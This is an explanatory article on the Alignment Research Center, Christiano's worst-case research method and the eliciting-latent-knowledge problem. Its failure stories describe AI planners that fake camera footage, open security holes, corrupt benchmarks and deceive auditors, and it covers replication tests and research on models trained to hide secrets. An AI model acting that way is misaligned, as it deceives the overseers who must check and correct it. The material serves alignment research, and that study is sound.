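# The Alignment Research Center: Paul Christiano's 2021 announcement and the research agenda that followed

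## The 2021 announcement and the organisation it started

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, founded it in 2021 to do theoretical research on how to build very capable AI systems that try to do what people want. He announced it in a post of a few short paragraphs, in which he assumed that readers knew how developers train such systems and why the training might go wrong.

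### Training and intent alignment

A modern AI system is a neural network, a very long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Instead of setting the weights by hand, developers choose a loss, a score for how badly the network does on a batch of examples, and then run gradient descent. For each weight, a computer works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, the weights w become w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to the weights and η is a small step size. After many repetitions, the network does well on the examples. A language model is first trained to predict what comes next in ordinary text. Training produces weights that work but doesn't explain to developers why they work.

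Predicting text is not the same as being useful, so developers add a further stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and further training shifts the main model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Christiano had a large part in this technique. METR, in its profile *Paul Christiano*, credits him with leading the research on *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, the 2017 paper that showed how to train systems on human comparisons of this kind. (METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and it began as a project inside ARC.)

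The announcement described ARC's subject as intent alignment, or getting an AI system to try to do what its operators want. By this definition, a model that gives a wrong medical answer out of ignorance can still be aligned, but a model that knows the right answer and gives a more pleasing one is not. The definition does not specify whose wishes should count. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session he held on 30 April and 1 May 2021, Christiano said that he preferred to keep alignment techniques separate from decisions about values, a position he had found "surprisingly controversial".

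Human feedback might fail to produce a model that is aligned in this sense because it can reward models with different aims equally. Suppose a company trains a model to manage its accounts, and auditors reward the reports that look sound. Training could produce a model that tries to keep sound accounts, or one that tries to get whatever it writes past the auditors. As long as the auditors catch every error, the two behave alike and earn the same reward, so the training doesn't favour the first over the second. They behave differently once they are good enough to hide a loss from any auditor, or once they meet a situation unlike any in training.

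Asked what alignment researchers had learned in the past ten years, Christiano pointed to the general form of this argument. He said machine learning will probably produce systems that are "trying" to do something, and that such a system can score well in training whatever it is trying to do. More capable systems can do this more easily because they know more about what will earn a good score. He therefore worried particularly about stronger systems, and more so if they come to know things in a form that people cannot follow. He did not consider this settled, and listed both how far models learn merely to look good to their trainers and how alien their knowledge will be among the main disagreements in the field. He still saw some value in human feedback. If a sudden jump in computing power had made AI risky that spring, he would have wanted labs to use human feedback with the best evaluations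 they could find.

### What Christiano announced

Christiano's *Announcing the Alignment Research Center* (2021) appeared on the forum LessWrong at 23:30 UTC on 26 April, when it was afternoon in California but past midnight in London. The time difference alone may explain why some sources, including a bibliography entry for the copy on Christiano's blog, mistakenly date it 27 April.

Christiano wrote that he had left OpenAI at the end of January and had since spent his time on planning, some theoretical research, logistics and time off. He was now working on ARC full-time and alone, and only on theory. His immediate goal was to build a small team that worked productively on theory. He did not yet know how he would hire, but he offered a form for people who wanted to be told when he was ready to do so. In the medium term, "maybe starting quite soon", he expected to implement and study techniques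 that came out of the theory, help machine learning labs adopt them, and work on forecasting and strategy for alignment.

In the post, Christiano also predicted a good chance that the work would bring large improvements in alignment within the next few years, and a good chance that leading labs would adopt them. He gave no numerical probabilities and did not say what would count as a large improvement, so the two forecasts are still hard to score fairly.

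In the post, Christiano did not set out a method, say which problem he would attack first, or explain why he was optimistic. One reader asked in the comments which parts of theoretical computer science he had in mind, and asked again a few days later in the question-and-answer session. Christiano answered that he meant learning theory above all. He thought cryptography, online algorithms and algorithmic game theory were good practice for the work because they also involve turning fuzzy problems into formal ones. He explained the worst-case method, his way of accepting and rejecting ideas, in a separate essay.

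The session gives much more detail than the announcement on how ARC was meant to do good. The first projects were meant to find algorithmic ideas, ideally a complete algorithm, that would work well in practice, that labs could adopt at once, and that would leave everyone better placed for later, harder alignment problems. ARC would then encourage adoption by publishing the ideas, talking to people at the labs, consulting for them, and advising outsiders who were pressing the labs to take alignment seriously and needed to know what to ask for. If the labs still did not adopt the ideas, Christiano thought researchers would gain from having a proposal that they all felt good about and could argue for together. He hoped eventually to offer labs well-justified advice on algorithms and deployment decisions, which a company could follow out of conviction or to look responsible.

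Much of this depends on whether such an algorithm can exist. Christiano put the odds at about 50-50 that someone could develop an algorithm for aligning powerful systems that looks on paper like it should just work. He thought this was his biggest disagreement with the people around him, who mostly doubted it but were glad for him to try. Another questioner asked how many ideas about as big as "learn human values by inverse reinforcement learning" (inferring what people want from what they do) still separated the field from safe human-level AI. His median was somewhere between 10 and 20, with significant probability on both zero and very high numbers. Given these answers, the announcement's "good chance" looks more like a hope for useful partial progress than a prediction that ARC would solve the problem.

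He also considered how the work might do harm. He might crowd out better researchers, or argue persuasively for wrong conclusions. Alignment techniques might bring dangerous AI sooner, either because developers need them to build anything powerful or because they make powerful systems profitable to deploy. Christiano ranked this last possibility as the least plausible on his list, but it is still awkward for ARC, because the plan relied on labs finding the techniques worth using.

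Christiano left OpenAI partly because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work, and he did not think OpenAI was the best place for it. He would probably have left earlier if he had not had to manage the alignment team after his colleague Geoffrey Irving left. Many of the people he talked to at the company had also left around the same time, which made staying less valuable. He also valued applied work, and counted making human feedback practical at OpenAI among the things he was proudest of. He argued that labs needed strong alignment teams because the world might fail through sloppy work at the critical moment even if alignment was not very hard, and because someone would have to test and adopt any big new idea that theorists produced. OpenAI still had such a team, under Jan Leike, and he still recommended it to applicants.

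### ARC since 2021

Christiano guessed in the session that he would hire about two researchers in 2021, and that if things went well ARC would then double every one to two years for a while. Mark Xu became his first research colleague. When ARC published a hiring post in December 2021, they were its only researchers, and ARC was looking to hire one or two more people in early 2022. It offered salaries of $150,000 to $400,000 a year and referred applicants to its new report on eliciting latent knowledge as the best guide to its work. Jacob Hilton, now vice-president of research, joined later.

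ARC does not seem to have been short of money. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, first gave it $265,000, then another $1.25 million over two years in November 2022, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*. Earlier that year, ARC had also received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt that November. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* that this money morally, if not legally, belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and promised to return it. It called the decision straightforward in its own case because it had spent little of the grant and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. In 2024 it returned the money to the bankruptcy estate, less legal and administrative expenses.

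The fastest-growing part of ARC was ARC Evals, a project run by Beth Barnes that tested whether the newest AI models could do dangerous things. Christiano advised the project, but it worked largely apart from his theoretical research. It first studied autonomous replication, meaning whether a model could keep itself running on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. The testers gave a model a task, such as installing a language model on a server, and repeatedly prompted it for its next action. They carried out the action if it was safe and legal, and otherwise simulated it, then gave the model the result. For example, if the model tried to email a stranger, a researcher received the email and wrote the reply.

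The team tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in this period, and METR still hosts its update on the two evaluations, dated 17 March 2023. Even the most capable public models seemed unable to manage fairly basic steps towards replication. This result offered limited reassurance because the team had not yet fine-tuned the models (trained them further) to remove particular weaknesses, and it said its evaluations were not robust.

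On 19 September 2023 the team announced that it would leave ARC, and on 4 December it took the name METR. METR has since become an established outside evaluator of the big developers. In 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, stress-tested OpenAI's internal monitoring, and raised commitments of around $71 million in about six months. In the 2021 announcement, Christiano had foreseen applied work and help for labs, and in a sense ARC delivered both. But he had expected to apply techniques that came out of ARC's theoretical research, and METR's tests did not come from that research. They measure what models can do and whether safeguards hold, but don't provide a method for aligning models.

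Christiano left ARC in 2024 to join the US AI Safety Institute, part of the federal standards agency NIST, and stayed on when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He says he was technical lead at both. In 2026 he returned to ARC as executive director, while still advising the government one day a week. He planned to spend the next six months advancing a research agenda whose most ambitious goals he gave about a 10% chance. ARC now lists five full-time researchers: Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer. Harshita Khera runs operations, and Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Ben Hoskin make up the board. Even the slower growth rate Christiano imagined in 2021 would have taken ARC from two researchers to about eleven by the end of 2026. The theory team has stayed well below that, though this comparison leaves out everyone who went to METR.

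On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, announced that Christiano was joining its board and the board's Safety and Security Committee. The Foundation describes him as only a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios, in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, reported that he was joining that board too. In his government role he recuses himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Some people in AI safety objected that ties to OpenAI keep researchers from speaking honestly about AI companies. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the industry was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion".

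Christiano's timelines have shortened a great deal since the announcement. In the 2021 session he gave 2065 as his median year for transformative AI, meaning AI that doubles the world economy every four years, with perhaps a 25% chance by 2040. He told readers not to hold him to it. In a November 2026 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. In September he had estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic loss of control over the next year, and in the interview he called the risk closer to 10% than to 1%. ARC had four decades to turn theory into something labs could use if the 2021 median was right, but on the newer figures it could have less time left than it has already spent.

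## Finding methods that survive the worst plausible case

Most ideas for keeping an AI system honest depend on what large networks learn, how they behave on unfamiliar inputs, and how both change as the networks grow. Nobody knows these facts yet. In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano proposed looking for training algorithms that would work however those facts turn out. He wanted to rule out what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. The algorithms also had to be competitive, meaning the resulting systems would not cost much more or perform much worse than systems trained without these precautions.

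### The procedure

Christiano starts from an unaligned benchmark, a simple description of how a developer might train a powerful system without worrying about alignment. He then alternates between proposing an aligned replacement and looking for a failure story, a concrete account of how the replacement leads to egregious misalignment. He rejects the replacement if he finds one plausible failure story, even if he thinks the story unlikely. He also rejects it if he can tell a story in which it is uncompetitive.

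His next step depends on where he is stuck. If he has no failure story for a broad family of algorithms, he tries to break the whole family at once. If that doesn't work, he specifies the algorithm in more detail, which makes it easier to attack. Once every algorithm he knows has failed, he studies the failure stories and tries to design one that handles them. If he can't, he adds detail to the stories to see whether they contradict themselves or anything he knows about the world. He sometimes writes down an explicit assumption as a result and throws out the stories that violate it. His example is the strategy-stealing assumption, roughly that whatever an unaligned AI can do to gain influence, people with aligned AI can do about as well.

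The work can succeed in two ways. Christiano might find a precise algorithm that still has no known failure story, which he would then implement and test. Or he might find a common core in the failure stories and develop it into a general account of why alignment is impossible in some hard case. Other researchers would then at least know which further facts about the world a working approach has to rely on.

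One reader pointed out in the comments that programming language researchers use the same kind of loop. The goal can be written as ∃x ∀y P(x, y), meaning that some training algorithm x is safe in every plausible world y. Since nobody can check every y at once, researchers pick an x, look for a y that breaks it, add that y to a list, find a new x that survives everything on the list, and repeat. In programming, a computer can often establish that no further counterexample exists, whereas the alignment loop stops when people run out of ideas for breaking x, which is much weaker evidence.

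### Three algorithms and how they fail

Christiano's first example is a planning system trained on human feedback. The AI sees the world through cameras and acts through motors. Developers train one network to predict what the cameras will show after a given sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and a reward model learns from their ratings. The deployed system searches for the plan whose predicted video would get the highest rating.

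In the failure story, the predicting network models reality better than the raters do. Some plans gain influence in ways that are obvious from the network's predictions but invisible to a person watching a video. The system could use that influence to take over the cameras and show fake footage, which can look better than any future it could really bring about. The search therefore picks a plan that covertly gathers resources and fakes the footage.

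Christiano thought this was pretty likely to happen eventually, but far from certain. He made the story more specific to test whether it was coherent. The system might change configuration files in a way that opens a security hole people can't understand, then send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. The system's job might be to design a computing cluster, and it might corrupt the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance. The story didn't contradict anything he knew, so he rejected the algorithm.

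The raters failed because they missed things, so the next proposal gives them help. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, passes those to copies of an AI assistant, and combines the answers. Developers train a stronger assistant to match what the person and the copies produced together, then repeat the process with it. In the camera problem, the assistants could point out consequences of a plan that the raters had overlooked. Debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, belongs to the same family of methods, and Christiano meant his failure story to apply to the whole family.

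Suppose the AI learned its model of the physical world by gradient descent on an enormous amount of video, trying many candidate models and keeping a good one. The model predicts what the cameras will see and also events out of view, such as what code a computer is running. Finding it took far more computation than the AI can do when answering a question, and the intermediate results are too many and too complex to store in its weights, so the search can't be divided into pieces that an assistant could handle and a person could check. If the developers refuse to use the model, they fall behind competitors who do use it. If they trust it, they face the problem of faked cameras again, because computers out of view may be faking the footage and amplification gives the developers no access to the part of the model that represents those computers.

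Imitative generalization tries to avoid the incomprehensible model. Developers search among descriptions of the world that a person can understand, perhaps with help from assistants, instead of running gradient descent over any model that fits. They look for a description that seems plausible to the person and lets the person predict the data, such as the next pixel of a video. The search maximizes log P(z) + log P(D | z), where P(z) is how plausible the description z seems before the person sees any data, and P(D | z) is the probability that a person using z would give to the data D. If the search works, the person can use the resulting description both to predict the video and to tell whether the camera has been hacked.

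A problem arises if the best description, z, is written entirely in terms of atoms, and the video data can be read straight off a simulation of them without working out which atoms make up a person or a camera. A further statement h could connect the atoms to these familiar things, but the combined description can't be more probable than z alone, so adding h lowers the first term or leaves it the same. The second term doesn't change, because z already predicted the data. Including h therefore gives a description no advantage in the search, and people get one that predicts every pixel but doesn't mention anything they care about.

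Christiano found this story inconsistent, because no computer can run a detailed simulation of physics that includes the computer itself. But the same difficulty returns if the AI reasons in a rough, high-level way about some parts of the world while still using concepts that are lower-level than people's, or just alien to them. He concluded that something like this could probably happen, and went back to repairing or replacing the algorithm.

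One commenter on *My research methodology* didn't see how this leads to egregious misalignment, arguing that people would surely notice they couldn't predict the high-level things they care about and could send the AI back to look for another model. The best answer seems to be the requirement to be competitive. If no comprehensible model does as well, people who refused the incomprehensible one would again fall behind whoever accepted it.

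### Why aim for the worst case

An algorithm that works in every plausible case may not exist, but Christiano argued that looking for one could still be easier than looking for an algorithm that works in practice. It is often quicker to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to work out how it will behave in reality. Researchers can spend much of their time on simple or extreme toy cases, since the algorithm has to work there too. They also don't need to forecast what future AI will look like or how soon it will come.

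In *My research methodology*, Christiano put the chance of finding an alignment strategy with no known plausible failure story at 25–50%, and later in the piece he defended the top of that range. He acknowledged that the estimate came from "a soup of optimistic intuitions". The problem had looked much harder to him ten years earlier. He thought people in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn why they can't, and the worst-case version of alignment seemed to him more like a theory problem than the messy practical version. Modern machine learning also relies largely on simple algorithms that look good on paper and keep working at larger scale, so an alignment algorithm might do the same. But he considered the imprecise problem statement a big reason for doubt, and feasibility was one of his biggest concerns about the approach.

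Even if theorists found a really good algorithm, Christiano expected applied work to eventually exceed theoretical work by orders of magnitude. Someone would have to measure, for example, whether the aligned system costs 1.01 times or 101 times as much as the unaligned one. He expected the case for safety to rest on convincing arguments and some years of trying and failing to find a failure story, rather than on a proof. He also gave perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only empirical work would matter, so he wanted both kinds of work to go on in parallel. In *Returning to ARC* (2026) he went further, writing that he had underrated scientific understanding in 2016 and that it should now make up the large majority of alignment work, with a little effort going to the most promising new methods.

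### Builder and Breaker

In December 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, restated the procedure as a game between two players. Builder proposes a way of training a model, and Breaker looks for a case in which it fails. The report uses the game on the narrower problem of getting a model to report what it knows, but a round is easy to follow with the human-feedback planner:

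1. Builder proposes to train on people's ratings of predicted videos.
2. Breaker describes a test case, a world in which the network predicts events better than the raters can follow them.
3. Builder says what a good result would be in that world, such as a planner that picks plans which really turn out well.
4. Breaker describes a bad result that the same training could produce, such as a planner that fakes the images and earns ratings at least as high.
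5. Builder can ask for more detail, and argue either that the story is inconsistent or that training would give the good result after all.

If Builder wins the argument, Breaker has to find another case. If Breaker wins, Builder needs another algorithm.

The third step, a useful addition to the 2021 essay, requires Builder to say what success would look like in Breaker's world. This makes it harder to blame a training method for failing in a case where nobody knows what it should have done. The report is also stricter about probability, since Builder can't dismiss Breaker's world as unlikely if it is logically consistent and physically possible. Both players may leave out details, as mathematicians do in informal proofs, provided they could fill them in if challenged.

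Christiano and colleagues gave another reason for this high standard. An approach that depends on AI being unable to outsmart people might work until AI reaches human level and then fail soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to develop another. It may also be hard to study this failure before the danger is close.

### Objections

Several of the failure stories involve networks that simulate physics at a low level or deduce conclusions from a fixed list of axioms, which is neater than how any real network works. Christiano agreed, but expected powerful models to take many steps that resemble deduction or physical modelling, mixed in with much else. He hadn't seen an alignment scheme that needed a model's complexity in order to work, so he doubted that a scheme that fails on simple reasoning would succeed on messy reasoning. He therefore treated the simple cases as a minimum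 standard that a scheme had to meet before moving on to harder ones. This seems right for schemes that treat the network as a black box, but less certain for schemes that exploit some regularity in how real networks learn. Researchers who discard an idea as soon as it fails in a toy case are unlikely to find schemes of the second kind, so the fact that Christiano hadn't seen any is weak evidence against them.

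Another worry is that "plausible" has no definition. One reader of the essay observed that a loose standard would admit anything logically and physically possible, while a strict one would reduce the method to ordinary planning for the likely case. Christiano replied that plausibility is a spectrum and needs no firm line, as long as the most plausible remaining failure becomes less and less plausible over time. He compared this to early cryptography, where people began with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and gradually arrived at precise definitions. He admitted that the comparison is imperfect, because nobody can specify a story about the world as fully as a theorist can specify the points and edges of a troublesome graph. His reply is good enough for the early stages, when failures are easy to find, but less satisfying at the end, when two people with different standards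 could disagree about whether ARC had succeeded. The 25–50% estimate has the same ambiguity.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to the optimism behind the project. Christiano had originally called egregious misalignment "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode". Yudkowsky found this description bizarre because, he said, they both agreed that such misalignment was the default result of optimizing for almost anything. He feared newcomers would conclude that a developer has to add unusual code to get a deceptive AI, when nobody could yet write down a concrete scheme that avoids one.

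Christiano changed the wording but kept his view. He compared egregious misalignment to a computer that starts logging its owner's keystrokes after unzipping a malicious file. This may well happen without countermeasures, but it is so far from what anyone wanted that well-written code should be able to prevent it, whatever the facts about compression. He also didn't accept that people's actual attempts to build useful AI would by default have the same result as optimizing for almost anything. The analogy makes it reasonable to look for a worst-case solution but doesn't show that one exists, and Christiano himself said that such failures needn't be easy to avoid.

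The alignment researcher Rohin Shah liked the loop but asked how Christiano decides that a failure story is good enough to stop work on an algorithm. People had raised hard cases for iterated amplification years earlier, such as translating between two languages with the help of people who each know only one, and Shah asked what had changed. Christiano answered that he has "a pretty low bar" and treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. But he also said that amplification had probably never been free of failure stories, and that until mid-2017 he still thought something like it might work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he had decided it needed more fundamental additions. So a known failure story didn't by itself make him give up an approach, and he often saw no clear distinction between changing an algorithm a lot and replacing it.

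Shah also felt that he could break any proposal by making the general complaint that nobody fully controls what patterns of thought a network learns or how they will behave in new circumstances. Christiano wanted a more specific story, one that says what kind of model results from training, why that model does well in training, and how it then does something terrible elsewhere. He adds detail a limited number of times and then makes a judgement. Shah accepted this but didn't think he could reproduce the judgement himself. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* contains a similar criticism, that both the essay and the December report describe the loop at a high level but lack detail on the individual steps. This makes the method harder to teach and harder for outsiders to check.

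Alex Turner (TurnTrout) made the most far-reaching complaint in the comments on Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. He thought the game pushes people to assume one speculative danger after another until they are searching "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". For example, developers might first train a model to imitate people and then reward it for approaching diamonds but not other objects. Breaker says the model might come to care about the reward process instead of diamonds, and researchers conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning won't work. Turner would rather ask which training settings make that outcome likely, a question that experiments on today's models could help answer.

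Demski replied that the game allows this. Builder can respond to a counterexample by running an experiment, or can argue for a conclusion that is only probable. If a plan needs at least one of ten coins to land heads, the chance that all ten land tails may be too high to accept, but with billions of coins that chance is negligible. Demski sees the players as partners, one mainly responsible for not missing good plans and the other for not accepting bad ones. Turner conceded that he was criticizing the game as he remembered people playing it, not the ideal version.

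They still disagreed about whether observations of present networks would carry over to much more capable ones. Demski doubted it, while Turner believed that experiments could narrow the uncertainty substantially. Rejecting an algorithm over a story that no current model bears out makes sense if Demski is right, but if Turner is right, ARC may be discarding ideas that a few months of experiments would have saved. On its website, ARC accepts that risk so that it can consider many ideas quickly, and warns that the method "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models".

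## Eliciting latent knowledge: the first problem ARC published

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report truthfully what it knows when people can't check the answer. Christiano and colleagues gave the problem this name in their December 2021 report. For example, a planner might choose a plan that fakes its own camera footage. To predict that footage correctly, its predicting network must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. If people could get the network to report the tampering, they could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

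### The vault and the reporter

The report's example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The owners can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the machinery well enough themselves, so they rely on a human-feedback planner like Christiano's earlier one. Its predictor forecasts the video each sequence of actions would produce, and the planner searches for sequences whose videos people would like. The diamond really is safe in some of these videos, but in others a thief has swapped it for a fake, or put up a screen that shows the camera a picture of the diamond, and the video looks just as good.

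ARC didn't want to depend on adding more cameras. They would help for a while, but a capable enough system might fool them too, and it seemed dangerous for owners to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from their own security system. Instead, ARC proposed adding a reporter, a second output branch that shares the computation the predictor uses to infer what is happening. The reporter takes a question, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, and outputs an answer.

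The owners can train the reporter only on questions they can answer themselves. They might let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious on video, and have people label what happened. They would then hope the reporter stays truthful when a stronger AI takes over.

To show how this could fail, Breaker supposes that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depends on which. Given the values of some variables, the predictor can compute probabilities for the rest. Its variables might represent what occupies each point in space. People have their own net, with variables such as where the diamond is.

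One possible reporter is the direct translator, which computes the human variables from the predictor's variables. To locate the diamond, it searches the points in space until it finds the one containing the diamond. Another is the human simulator, which takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and infers what a person who saw them would conclude. If z is everything the predictor has computed, v the predicted video, a the actions and q the question, the direct translator computes T(z, q) and the human simulator computes H(v, a, q).

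In every training case, people can tell what happened from the video v and the actions a, so the translator T and the human simulator H give the same answers and have the same loss. The data therefore doesn't favour T. If a thief steals the diamond but the camera still shows it in place, T outputs that the diamond is gone, while H outputs that it is safe. Mistakes in the training labels favour H, because it reproduces them and so has a lower loss than T.

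ARC kept to a narrow version of the problem to avoid arguing about what knowledge is. The questions concern plain facts about the world, and Breaker must describe a case where the answer is clearly wrong and the model clearly had the information. For example, the model might correctly predict how a theft will change what the camera shows, but answer that no theft took place.

### Better-informed judges

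Builder's first idea is to collect labels that the human simulator would get wrong. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then records what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person could find. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer answers incorrectly and is penalized in training.

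Breaker responds by proposing a better simulator, which reasons as well as possible using human concepts and therefore checks all hundred flaws. This simulator matches the operator's labels wherever the direct translator does, and fails only later, when the vault's AI exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows.

Builder then gives people AI assistants to help them do science, so that they learn about the transistors too. ARC assumed for the sake of argument that these assistants would be honest. Breaker answers that gradient descent may still acquire some knowledge with less computation than any process people can follow. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold could take far less computation to train than one that can also explain why each protein folds that way. A solution has to be competitive, so the science must stop when the available computation runs out,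 and the predictor may still know things that people don't. A reporter that simulates these best-informed people gets every training question right but misses any tampering that relies on knowledge only the predictor has.

Imitative generalization fails again here because the best description of the world may have no variable for a diamond, a problem ARC called ontology mismatch.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, later proved a general result about training on people's judgements. They count an answer as honest if it is the one the AI considers most probable. They showed that if the evaluators make mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, every AI that performs optimally on the training objective under all conditions simulates the evaluators. Even if the evaluators would make mistakes only outside training, a training method that is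 indifferent between equally capable AIs may still produce an AI that simulates them.

The title overstates the theorem, which doesn't cover methods that look inside the model and use what they find to select one kind of reporter over another. ARC had already concluded that it would need such methods. The proof also assumes that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables, so it doesn't address ontology mismatch, which ARC saw as a core difficulty.

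### Penalties on the reporter

Since the two reporters answer the training questions equally well, Builder adds a penalty to the loss for some internal feature of the reporter. Training should then favour whichever reporter has the lower penalty.

Builder first penalizes complex reporters, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think about the world, while the direct translator only has to map the predictor's variables to human ones. Builder can even train a separate reporter for a single question, so that the translator has to map only a few variables.

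Breaker's counterexample is a very large predictor. As the predictor grows, the human model stays the same size, but the dictionary can keep growing. For the question of how many people are in the room, the dictionary is fairly short if the predictor represents the world as solid objects, longer if it uses molecules, and longer again for atoms or fields. Past some point, even the dictionary for this one question is more complex than the human model, and the penalty selects the simulator.

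Builder next penalizes computing time. The simulator has to reason through the human model to answer even one question, whereas the translator can look up results the predictor has already computed. Lookups take longer as the predictor grows, so the previous counterexample would work here too if the simulator's running time were fixed. But that time may grow as well, because people's picture of the world contains problems that are practically impossible to solve exactly, such as reading an encrypted message without the key. The simulator can only approximate solutions to these, and better approximations take longer. The translator reuses the predictor's work, so its advantage might last as models grow.

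Breaker answers that the training questions may not require such hard reasoning. If the simulator can handle all of them in a fixed amount of time, a large enough predictor again makes translation slower than simulation. Adding encrypted messages to the training set might not help, because both reporters could fail on them. Builder would need questions that take the simulator a lot of computation but that the translator can answer with little, by using work already done. ARC couldn't rule out that a clever dataset might contain such questions. It left the question open, but was more hopeful here than about any of the earlier counterexamples.

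One refinement penalizes the reporter for how far into the predictor's calculation it reads. The predictor works out that the thief has taken the diamond before it works out the final video, so the translator can stop early. Breaker then imagines a thief who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect it. Once the tampering is done, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it is safe remains uncertain. A reporter that stops once it can establish either "the diamond is safe" or "people will think so" therefore stops earlier than the translator and gives the wrong answer.

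Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance that major progress would change ARC's picture of the problem within a year.

### The 2022 prize

In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC invited outsiders to play Builder and offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a good proposal, with a deadline of 15 February 2022. According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, it assessed 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded a total of $70,000 to eight of them. ARC's final results post reported 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800.

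A prize meant that a proposal got past every counterexample ARC had already listed, not that ARC thought it worked. ARC then described a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals, and these families covered about 90% of the entries.

One popular idea was to reward the reporter when a second AI could use its answers, for example to guess the predictor's internal state. A simulator's answers ought to be less useful for this, because they describe what people would believe instead of what is happening. But a reporter could pass hidden information to the second AI through its choice of words, and proposals that didn't prevent this got at most an honourable mention. The better ones restricted the wording and required the answers to be consistent with one another. ARC replied that a reporter could still encode information in its answers about facts that no observation settles, such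 as what is happening on the dark side of the moon or, in some cases, whether someone has tampered with the camera.

Another family of proposals relied on continuity. Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of video. The simulator's answer flips between the ninth attempt and the tenth, although almost nothing has changed in the room. Training could penalize such jumps whenever the predictor's internal state has barely changed. This fails if the predictor represents the world in something like sentences. Adding the word "not" would then barely alter the state but describe a very different world, so an honest translator's answer would have to jump too.

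Other entrants proposed training a series of reporters alongside gradually more complex predictors, and penalizing each reporter for differing from the last. Translation might be easiest for the first predictor, and small updates might then preserve it. Many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a model that is honest early in training will stay honest. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that at some point adds a completely new way of representing the world. The reporter would have to learn to translate the new representation all at once, and it may be simpler to add a human simulator for that part. The remaining families of proposals included limiting how much of the predictor's state the reporter could read, and using the reporter to edit that state and checking whether the consequences made sense.

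ARC was surprised by how much the proposals converged, mostly on approaches it had already considered. This might mean that few good ideas remained, but every entrant had also read the same report and was trying to beat the same counterexamples. Mark Xu wrote in the comments that ARC had "mostly ruled out" a simple trick but had found no core obstruction, and put the chance of a complete worst-case solution at perhaps one in three. One reader thought it was a mistake to demand a solution for every possible model, because more than one reporter will always fit the training data, and choosing between them requires some assumption about the model's structure.

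### Reading secrets out of language models

Researchers have since built systems that resemble ARC's reporter. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, which they called oracles, to answer questions in ordinary language about a model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They gave the oracle a prompt of placeholder words followed by a question, and added the activations being asked about to the oracle's own at the placeholders. The roughly one million training examples included questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in guessing nearby words.

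They then used a test from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, in which Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while refusing to reveal it. One kind of model gave hints about a secret word, another tailored its advice to the user's gender, and a third followed an instruction written in a simple code. The oracles had not been trained on activations from models modified in this way. The oracles named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals, and identified the coded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

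Researchers can elicit some secrets from a model without access to its internals. One of the most effective techniques Cywiński and colleagues tried was to begin the model's reply with "My secret is" and let the model finish it.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that oracles read a secret-keeping model worse after training on that model's own activations. They trained models to hint at one of five secret words, then compared oracles with different training. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model, before it had a secret, gave the exact word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret did so 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret only 35%. The differences were smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about the word.

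The researchers could still detect the word inside the oracles that failed to name it, so a reporter can contain the right information without outputting it. The oracles may have learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout their training and never helped them tell one answer from another. That would differ from the failure ARC feared, in which a reporter simulates a person's beliefs.

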